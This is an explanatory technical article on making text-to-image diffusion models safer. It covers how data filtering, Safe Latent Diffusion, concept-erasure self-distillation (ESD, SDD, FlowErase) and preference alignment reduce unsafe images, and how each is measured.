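# Safety training of text-to-image diffusion models by self-distillation and preference alignment

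## How does an image generator come to produce unsafe images, and how is that measured?

Text-to-image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Imagen, turn a written prompt into a picture. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Developers train them on enormous collections of captioned images from the web. These collections contain pornography, gore and hateful imagery, and the trained models can imitate all of it.

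Safety training is any change to a pretrained model's weights (the numbers set during training) intended to make unsafe images less likely. In self-distillation, the model learns to match targets that come from its own harmless predictions. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of images to favour the safe one in each pair. Both approaches act on the noise estimate that a diffusion model makes at every step.

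### From noise to picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe on which later image models build. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes random (Gaussian) noise into it over $T$ steps, 1,000 in their experiments. Nobody has to simulate the steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

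The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is the image with a slight grain and $x_T$ is practically pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and the step number and estimates the noise that went in. The training loss is the squared error of this noise estimate, averaged over random images, steps and draws of noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

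The network cannot predict the noise exactly, since many combinations of image and noise produce the same $x_t$. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the best possible prediction under this loss as $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]$, the average of all the noise that could have led to $x_t$. This average is taken over the training images, so the developers' choice of images determines which clean images the network treats as likely sources of $x_t$.

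Generation runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and at each step subtracts a scaled portion of the noise estimate, then adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the amount of noise that step $t$ added during training, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the fresh noise.

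To follow a prompt, the network needs it as a further input. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) describes how Stable Diffusion does this. A text encoder, usually CLIP, turns the prompt into vectors. CLIP places images and their captions close together in one vector space. The program then draws random noise, the denoising network refines it, typically over 50 steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Until decoding, the program works on a compressed version of the image, the "latent", which saves a great deal of computation. The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image grid in stages and enlarges it again. At each position in the image, its cross-attention layers compute how relevant each word of the prompt is and mix in the word vectors accordingly.

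An image's content takes shape very early in generation. Liu and co-authors began generating an image from a prompt about a girl covered in blood in a bathroom, then switched after one step to a prompt about a dog on the grass. The finished picture still contained blood. This is only one example, but it shows that a defence acting during generation may have to act almost immediately.

### Classifier-free guidance

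A network that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. Nearly all text-to-image systems therefore exaggerate the prompt's influence by a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the condition $c$ (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) with an empty token at random, so that one network learned to make both a conditional noise estimate, with the prompt, and an unconditional one, without it. At each step of generation the program computes both and combines them:

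$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

The guidance scale $s$ controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$, with $s = 1 + w$.) The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the prompt has no effect when $s = 0$, and when $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary conditional estimate. Above 1, the result moves past the conditional estimate, further from the unconditional one. The images then match the prompt more closely but vary less.

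A noise estimate is approximately $-\sigma_t$ times the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, where $\sigma_t$ now stands for the noise level at step $t$. By Bayes' rule, the bracketed difference between the two estimates is then proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x_t)$, where $p(c \mid x_t)$ is the probability that an observer would assign the description $c$ to the image. Adding the difference makes the image more recognisable as $c$, so subtracting it when $c$ is the word "nudity" steers the image away from nudity. Ho and Salimans caution that the identity holds for exact estimates, while a trained network supplies only approximate ones. In practice, subtracting the difference works well enough that several safety methods rely on it.

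### Five places to intervene

Developers can try to prevent unsafe images by acting on the training data, the prompt, the sampling process (the step-by-step generation), the model's weights, or the finished image.

Prompt filters take little compute, but they let some unsafe images through. Liu and his co-authors explain that the same prompt can produce a harmless image from one model and an unsafe one from another, or even from the same model with a different random seed, and that users can rephrase a forbidden request. A classifier that checks the finished image is more accurate, but it adds delay and computation because the model must generate the whole image first.

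*Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, intervenes during sampling and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It computes a third noise estimate for a text that lists unsafe concepts, such as "hate, harassment, violence", and uses the reversed guidance just described to push the image away from them. Liu and his co-authors raise three objections to safety training, which does change the weights: it can degrade harmless images, cleverly worded prompts can still get around it, and a company can no longer offer unrestricted output to some customers and restricted output to others.

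A company that keeps its model on its own servers can combine all these defences, and users cannot tamper with them. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the defences, because prompt and image filters are separate code that runs before or after the network, and safe sampling is a few extra lines in the loop that calls the network. Stable Diffusion came with an image classifier for withholding explicit pictures, but Schramowski and colleagues found that the public website Lexica generated images that the classifier would have withheld.

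Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten of the most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civit AI. Their prompts asked for sexual, violent or personally compromising pictures. No model refused any prompt, and a commercial moderation service rated an average of only 35.5% of the images as safe. When people download models like these, the defences they get with the file are those built into the weights, through the choice of training data or later safety training.

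### What cleaning the training data achieves

Evidence from Stable Diffusion suggests that training data affect whether a model produces unsafe images. Its developers trained it on 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from the LAION-5B collection, including images that LAION's creators had labelled as potentially inappropriate but had not removed. Schramowski and colleagues searched this collection for the 100 images closest to the phrase "Japanese body" and found that about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% for fifty countries. When they gave Stable Diffusion prompts of the same form, more than 75% of its images for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%.

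Stable Diffusion 2.0, a later version, was trained on data filtered to remove sexual content. On test prompts from the sexual category, the share of flagged images fell only from 35% to 29%, and across all categories it barely changed (39% and 40%). But version 2.0 also had a different text encoder, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filter.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) made this comparison under controlled conditions. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on image collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. The model uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Like the diffusion models above, it turns noise into an image in steps, but it learns the direction from noise to image rather than the noise itself. The base collection held 7.94 million images, all made by other image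 generators. LlavaGuard, a classifier for unsafe images, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%.

The researchers deleted the unsafe images to bring their share to 0%, duplicated them to raise it to 5% and 9.6%, and drew smaller samples of 1 million and 100,000 images. Each model then generated 10,000 images from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts (ones likely to produce unsafe content). The researchers measured the following rates with LlavaGuard.

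| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| about 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| about 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| about 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

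The rate of unsafe output rose with the proportion of unsafe images in the training data, not their number. Two models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images had rates of 20.6% when those images made up 1.2% of the collection and 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. With the proportion held at 1.2%, the models trained on 8 million and 1 million images did not differ significantly. The rate was higher with 100,000 images, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the collection being too small to train a good model. Doubling the training time of a model with 0.6% unsafe data barely changed its rate, from 18.4% to 18.8%. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but much the same pattern across the seven models.

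Unsafe training images increased unsafe output only on adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, whatever its training data. The increase also varied by type of content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but raising contamination from 0% to 1.2% increased weapons output by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up a smaller share of the data, but its output rose by 1.8 points.

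The top row of the table is more important for safety training. A model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for one prompt in six. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images, the researchers rebuilt the collection from images that all four classifiers passed, and the rate fell to 13.6%. To test whether synthetic training images were the cause, they trained on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed, and the rate rose to 23.1%. The rate was lowest, at 9.6%, when they used the original filtered collection and replaced the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to remove its unsafe associations.

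Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining rate of unsafe images mainly to the generative network, which can compose an unsafe scene out of parts that are each harmless. They reach this explanation largely by elimination. They also computed a single "unsafe direction" in the encoder's output and removed it, but the rate barely changed (15.6% before, 16.8% after). This rules out one simple mechanism in the encoder, though the SafeCLIP result shows that the encoder does contribute.

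Chance may account for part of the drop from 16.6% to 13.6%, because five training runs of the 0% model, each sampled with five random seeds, gave rates from 11.4% to 20.1%. That range is approximate, since the first row and first column of the published grid contain identical numbers, probably because of a copying error. The averages still differ, at 17.7% for clean data and 21.8% for 1.2% contamination, and no run came near zero.

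Filtering therefore reduces unsafe images without measurably lowering image quality, but most of them remain. On the adversarial prompts alone, removing all flagged images from the training data lowered the unsafe rate from 28.2% (the model with 5% unsafe data) to 18.3%, a reduction of about a third. The gain is also fragile. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0% model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that the four classifiers had passed as safe, its unsafe rate rose to 25.3%. They suspect that the extra training made the model better at rendering everything.

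To filter the training data of a finished model, a developer must retrain it from the start. Among 17 models with public weights from late 2022 to early 2026, the unsafe rate rose by about six points a year, though greater realism may explain some of the rise. Friedrich and colleagues consider changing the generative model itself, during or after training, the most workable remedy in the near term, but they did not test any of the safety-training methods that attempt this.

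### The yardsticks

Most studies of safety training rely on a small set of automatic measures, several of which come from Schramowski and colleagues.

**I2P**, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, is a list of 4,703 prompts by real users in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The prompts come from searching Lexica, a collection of Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, for 26 keywords and taking the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each. Lexica matches keywords to the pictures rather than to the wording of the prompts, so many of the prompts look innocent, and a text classifier rated only 1.5% of them toxic. Because the prompts were selected for the pictures they produced in Stable Diffusion, the list may miss prompts that produce unsafe images in other models. The prompts also weren't written to defeat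 a particular defence, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

**Q16** is a classifier for inappropriate images of all kinds. It was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated on a five-point scale from immoral to praiseworthy, and it flags images it predicts would score below 2.5, so its judgments reflect the views of raters from one country. It also tends to flag images too readily, and it handles nudity poorly because the rated photographs contained hardly any. Schramowski and colleagues therefore added **NudeNet**, a nudity detector, and counted only exposed genitals, so images that are provocative in other ways pass this check. NudeNet results depend heavily on which body parts researchers count.

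The **inappropriate probability (IP)** is the share of generated images that the classifiers flag. In the original protocol, the model generates ten images for each I2P prompt, and an image counts as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 39% overall, with category scores ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the overall score to 9%. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that false alarms alone would produce about that figure, so differences below 10% are hard to interpret.

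IP also depends on the classifier. On the same images from the 0% model in *No Safe Dose*, the four classifiers gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3%, so figures from studies with different classifiers are not comparable. IP does not measure image quality either. Friedrich and colleagues' models had an unsafe rate of zero early in training, when they still produced only noise.

For that reason researchers report measures of quality alongside it. The **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two clouds of features lie, from their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

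$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. The value depends on which real images are used. Ho and colleagues obtained 3.17 for their model against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. FID also doesn't always match human judgment. As Schramowski and colleagues strengthened their method, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, yet people judged the safer images equal or better in about 63% of comparisons. In text-to-image work, the prompts and real images usually come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, so FID may barely change when a model gets worse at harmless subjects close to the forbidden one, such as swimwear or classical sculpture.

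FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt. **CLIPScore** measures this as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, where higher is better. Some papers multiply it by 100, and others report a distance, for which lower is better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with CLIP, so the score is not an independent check on that model. The score is also a single number for the whole prompt, so it does not show whether the model drew two dogs when the user asked for three. Structured tests of prompt-following check such details.

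## How does self-distillation remove an unsafe concept?

Self-distillation for safety grew out of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which corrects the noise estimate during sampling without any training. In 2023, two groups trained this correction into the model's weights. Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains a model to reproduce the correction, while Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD) trains the model to match a simpler target instead. All three methods do arithmetic on the conditional and unconditional noise estimates of classifier-free guidance.

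### Subtracting the concept during sampling

SLD's third noise estimate, the one for unsafe concepts, comes from a text $u$. Schramowski and colleagues listed twenty concepts in it, from "hate" and "nudity" to "weapons" and "cruelty". The method extends the guidance formula with a term that pushes away from $u$:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\Big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \mu \odot \big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, u) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

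The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero wherever the prompt's estimate exceeds the unsafe estimate by a threshold $\lambda$ or more, so that SLD leaves those parts of the image alone. Elsewhere it equals the gap between the two estimates times a "safety scale", with a cap of 1. (The published formula prints a maximum where a cap requires a minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap.)

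Two refinements limit the damage to the rest of the picture. A warm-up period delays the correction for the first few steps so the composition can form. A momentum term carries part of each correction over to the next step, which strengthens the correction wherever its direction stays the same. Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and measured the inappropriate probability (IP) of each on the I2P prompts. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 39% on the same prompts.

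| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold $\lambda$ | IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

The medium setting might put a nude figure in a bikini. The stronger settings added more cloth, until the figure wore something like a dress. A cruder technique, the negative prompt, replaces the usual empty text with the unsafe text. It reached 18%, about the same as the medium setting, but it always changes the image a great deal and offers no fine control.

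SLD needs three passes through the network at each step instead of two.

### Training the subtraction into the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, made the correction part of the weights, where users cannot simply switch it off. Their method, ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$. Training moves the second copy's noise estimate for the unsafe concept towards a target that the frozen copy supplies:

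$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, u) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, u) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big)$$

The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with its sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the reversal. The loss is the squared distance between the two sides.

ESD needs the concept's name but no images. At each training step, the copy being trained generates a partly denoised image of the concept. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that image, once with the concept's name and once without it, and ESD combines the two estimates into the target. *CRCE* (2025), a later paper on concept erasure, classifies ESD as self-distillation because every target comes from the model's own predictions.

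The result depends on which weights the developer trains. Changes to the cross-attention layers mostly affect prompts that name the concept, while the other layers contribute to the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits removing an artist's style, while ESD-u trains only the other layers. They chose ESD-u for nudity because many I2P prompts produce nude images without mentioning nudity.

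Each model generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. Exposed body parts were found in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 134 from ESD-u at strength 1, and 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

A stronger reversal removed more nudity but did more damage to other images. At strengths of 1, 3 and 10, ESD-u eliminated 83%, 88% and 92% of the nudity cases, while an image classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. Erasing a whole class of object also affected other classes. In ten models, each with one class erased, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and to 63.2% on the other nine. Some erasures were superficial. The classifier still recognised 54.2% of the churches after ESD had erased "church", because the model had mainly stopped drawing the crosses.

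### Aiming for the unconditional estimate

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, objected to ESD's choice of target. It has guidance built into it, and guidance acts a second time when the finished model generates an image. Their method, SDD, drops the reversed term and trains the estimate for the unsafe concept to equal the unconditional estimate:

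$$L_{\mathrm{SDD}} = \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, u) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means the training program treats the unconditional estimate as fixed when it calculates how to change the weights.

A single element of the latent is enough to show the difference. Suppose that the original model's unconditional estimate for this element is 0.2 and its estimate for the prompt "nudity" is 0.6. The usual guidance scale for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 7.5, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detect-and-Guide*. Guidance then gives

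$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 3.2,$$

which is a strong push towards nudity. ESD at strength 3 trains the conditional estimate towards

$$0.2 - 3 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = -1.0.$$

If training succeeds, guidance at a scale of 7.5 turns the new gap of −1.2 into a final estimate of −8.8, an even larger push in the opposite direction. SDD's target is 0.2, so successful training reduces the gap between the two estimates to zero, and guidance leaves the result at 0.2 at any scale. In effect, the model treats the word "nudity" as an empty prompt.

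This calculation assumes that the unconditional estimate stays at 0.2, but SDD does not enforce that. The same weights produce both estimates, so changing one can shift the other. ESD's target for a given latent is fixed because it comes from a frozen copy of the model, whereas SDD recomputes its target at every step from the model being trained. If both estimates drifted together towards a useless value, the loss would stay low.

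SDD's target also means the developer doesn't have to name a replacement for each erased concept. Concept Ablation, a method from the same year with the same kind of loss, requires one, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". Kim and colleagues point out that "nudity" and "violence" have no obvious replacement.

### SDD step by step

SDD starts with two identical copies of the model, a student and a teacher. To remove one concept, it repeats the following steps.

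1. It draws random noise and picks a random stopping point in the generation process.
2. The teacher denoises as far as the stopping point, with the concept's name as its prompt and ordinary guidance at a scale of 3. The result is a half-finished image of the unsafe concept.
3. The student estimates the noise in this latent twice, once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt.
4. The program computes the loss and adjusts the student's cross-attention layers to reduce it.
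5. The program moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

After 1,500 repetitions, the developer keeps the teacher and discards the student.

In SDD, the teacher generates the latents and the student's own unconditional estimate serves as the target, whereas in most forms of distillation the teacher supplies the targets. The latents have to show the unsafe concept because that is where the student's conditional and unconditional estimates differ in the way training should correct. Generating the latents also means the developer doesn't have to collect and store unsafe pictures. Kim and colleagues found that the word "nudity" alone worked better for this step than longer prompts, and they suspect that detailed prompts produce less varied images.

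Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the loss by moving either estimate. It could raise the unconditional estimate from 0.2 towards 0.6, making the model drift towards nudity when it had no prompt. With the stop-gradient, training no longer moves the unconditional estimate to reduce the loss, although that estimate can still move as a side effect.

Like ESD-x, SDD trains only the cross-attention layers. The only prompt in the loss is the concept's name, so any effect on another prompt, such as "Japan body", comes from weights that the two prompts share.

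The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's:

$$\theta^* \leftarrow m\,\theta^* + (1-m)\,\theta, \qquad m = 0.999$$

Each step replaces a thousandth of the teacher's weights with the current student's. After 1,500 steps, the original weights still make up about 22% of the teacher ($0.999^{1500} \approx 0.22$), and the rest is a blend of the students from all the steps.

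Using a slow average as the teacher has two benefits. First, the teacher continues to supply unsafe latents after the student stops depicting the concept, which happens within about 500 steps. The student's own images would then leave little to correct. Second, the teacher keeps abilities that the student loses through catastrophic forgetting. When Kim and colleagues erased Vincent van Gogh's style and prompted the models for his sunflowers, the student produced photorealistic flowers, while the teacher still produced paintings, though no longer in his style. With too much training, the student produced geometric patterns or plain backgrounds unrelated to the prompt. Drift in the unconditional estimate could cause this. The teacher mostly avoided this collapse, but Kim and colleagues still recommend inspecting images from intermediate checkpoints.

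Self-distillation takes much less computation than training a model on filtered data. Kim and colleagues report that 1,000 steps of ESD take about an hour on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia 3090. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours.

### Removing several concepts at once

A company would rarely want to erase only nudity. Kim and colleagues argue that reversed guidance works poorly for a long list of concepts, because the concepts' directions may partly cancel when one noise estimate represents them all.

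SDD makes two changes to remove a list of concepts. At each step, the teacher generates its latent from a single concept, such as "blood", while the student's conditional estimate uses a prompt that joins all the concepts. The cross-attention layers can then respond to the words that match the picture. In Kim and colleagues' trials, this worked better than also generating the latents from the full list.

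### What SDD achieved in 2023

Kim and colleagues tested for nudity with prompts of the form "[country] body" for the fifty countries with the largest economies, generating 100 images per country. They counted an image as nude if its NudeNet score was above 0.7. In a second experiment, they removed all twenty concepts on Schramowski and colleagues' list together and generated five images for each I2P prompt, which they classified using Q16 alone with a threshold of 0.7.

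| Method | Nudity, one concept removed | Nudity, 20 removed | Harmful I2P images, 20 removed | CLIPScore, 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 74.18% | 74.18% | 24.42% | 0.2771 |
| Negative prompt | 20.44% | 63.78% | 9.51% | 0.2659 |
| SLD, medium | 70.02% | 74.16% | 7.42% | 0.2720 |
| SLD, maximum | 4.30% | 56.78% | 5.19% | 0.2572 |
| ESD-x, strength 3 | 14.32% | 47.38% | 13.04% | 0.2631 |
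| SDD | 1.68% | 12.62% | 5.03% | 0.2560 |

SDD has a large advantage on nudity, especially with twenty concepts, where every other method left nudity in at least 47% of the images. On the broader I2P test, it has no clear lead over SLD's maximum setting, as the two rates, 5.03% and 5.19%, differ by about 38 images out of 23,515.

Removing twenty concepts also made images match their prompts less closely. CLIPScore on ordinary COCO captions fell from 0.2771 to 0.2560, compared with 0.2673 when SDD removed nudity alone. SLD at its maximum setting lowered the score by nearly as much.

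The absolute rates depend on this set-up. For the unmodified model, Schramowski and colleagues had measured a rate of 35% on almost the same prompts with a narrower definition of nudity, and 39% on I2P with their combined classifiers.

The choice of training length may have biased the final test in SDD's favor. Kim and colleagues chose 1,500 steps after measuring the nudity rate for "Japan body", "United States body" and "Germany body", three of the fifty prompts in that test. In the same trial, ESD stopped improving early and still produced explicit images after 2,000 steps, while SDD's rate kept falling almost to zero.

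The comparison also contradicts Gandikota and colleagues on which layers to train. They had found ESD-u best for nudity, but on the "body" prompts ESD-u at strength 3 left 43.30% of the images nude, three times the rate of ESD-x. The two tests used different prompts, and neither shows which method is better for prompts in general. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) favours ESD-x because ESD-u can seriously degrade the concepts a developer wants to keep.

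Broken images can also produce a low nudity rate. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe. They propose using a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and answer in text, to classify images as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or unrelated to the prompt. Kim and colleagues' detector could not have identified unrelated images, but their randomly chosen samples for "Japan body" are reassuring because they show clothed people and recognisably Japanese settings.

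Prompts that openly asked for nudity were harder to handle. For one that described a woman as "fully nude naked", SDD's images showed fewer exposed body parts than ESD's but still showed some. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove a concept completely. *All but One* (2023), which proposes a rival method, criticises ESD and SDD for altering the layout and meaning of images before they erase the concept well.

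### What later erasure methods achieved

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to erase nudity, and most report how many body parts or images NudeNet flags on I2P. These counts are comparable only within one paper. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports 406, and *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports 1,234. Relative reductions are more comparable across papers. In *Uni-AdaVD*, ESD lowers the count by 80%, from 406 to 83, which is close to the 83% reduction that Gandikota and colleagues measured.

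Some later work concerns the choice of target. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure* uses the empty prompt for nudity, as SDD does, and reduces 1,234 exposed regions to 224 in a cautious version and 180 in an aggressive one. Image quality is worse in the aggressive version, with an FID of 29.64 compared with 27.33. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead searches for a suitable replacement concept and reports an FID of 14.20, better than the 15.52 of its nearest competitor. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that ESD leaves so much nudity behind because it uses reversed guidance as its target.

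Methods that act during sampling have also improved, which weakens the case for training when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Li and colleagues correct only the part of the image that shows nudity, which they locate with the model's own cross-attention after tuning the text vectors on just five unsafe and three safe pictures. Kil and colleagues also work region by region, and they steer each region towards a safe counterpart, such as a clothed person, as well as away from the unsafe concept. They report results comparable to those of methods that retrain the model. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) claims the largest reduction, with over 98% fewer nude images on I2P than SAFREE, an earlier sampling method. SAFREE left 82 nude images, ESD-u left 55, and MACE, which edits the weights, left 123.

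The older training methods work less well on newer image generators. FLUX, a widely used family of models, uses flow matching, replaces the U-Net with a transformer, and adds a second text encoder. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied ESD to FLUX.1 Schnell, and the number of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 602 to 419, a 30% reduction compared with about 80% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they used ESD to erase twelve concepts at once (nudity plus various artistic styles and objects), 482 body parts remained. They did not test SDD.

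FlowErase-OPD also uses distillation, but with several teachers. The teachers are twelve versions of the model, each with one concept erased by *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a method that rewards the model for leaving the concept out. A single student learns from all twelve. The student is a LoRA, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. As the student generates an image, training pulls its prediction at each step towards that of the teacher whose erased concept appears in the prompt.

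A thirteenth teacher, the frozen original model, supplies the targets for harmless COCO captions. This anchor directly counters the drift that SDD allows by tying the student's behaviour on ordinary prompts to the original model's. Sun and colleagues found that the student hardly learned to erase anything when the anchor had too much weight, so they introduced it gradually and adjusted its weight according to the concept that was hardest to remove.

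NudeNet detected 602 exposed body parts in the original model's images, and 66 after FlowErase-OPD erased all twelve concepts. Image quality and prompt-following on COCO improved slightly. A FLUX model with only nudity erased by *FlowErase-RL* had 53 detections. Most of the reduction was in armpits, bellies and breasts, which made up most of the original detections. Detections of exposed genitalia rose from 5 to 11 under FlowErase-OPD, but the increase may not be real, because 8 of the 11 were of male genitalia, for which Gandikota and colleagues had warned that NudeNet gives many false positives.

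## How can a diffusion model learn from pairs of images?

Self-distillation needs only the name of an unwanted concept, while preference training needs pairs of images for the same prompt, with a label that marks one image as preferred. The preference can be based on any quality, such as beauty, fit to the prompt or safety. The standard method for diffusion models is Diffusion-DPO, which adapts a technique for language models called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Its derivation starts from a score for each image, but the final loss uses only errors in noise estimates.

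### From choices to rewards

Suppose that every image $x$ has a reward $r(c, x)$ for the prompt $c$, and that a better image has a higher reward. Nobody can observe the reward directly, but people can choose between two images. The Bradley-Terry model links their choices to the rewards:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x^w$ is the preferred image (the "winner"), $x^l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not a noise level. The probability of choosing $x^w$ is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if the reward of $x^w$ is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it.

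An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this formula to train a reward model, a separate network that scores images. It then trains the generator to produce images with high scores. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* lists several drawbacks. The generator has to produce fresh images for every update, training can be unstable, and the generator may exploit flaws in the reward model.

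### A reward with a penalty

RLHF limits this exploitation by charging the generator for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the generator from before training. For each prompt, it looks for the model $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c, x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

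The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(p(x \mid c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)$ over images from $p$. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as $p$ produces images that the reference model would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly this term penalizes differences from the reference model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward is accurate and preserves variety in its outputs.

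This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why $p^*$ is the best model, we can put both terms of the objective under one average, as *FestDPO* (2026) does in its derivation. The objective then equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z(c)$. The second part does not depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $p = p^*$.

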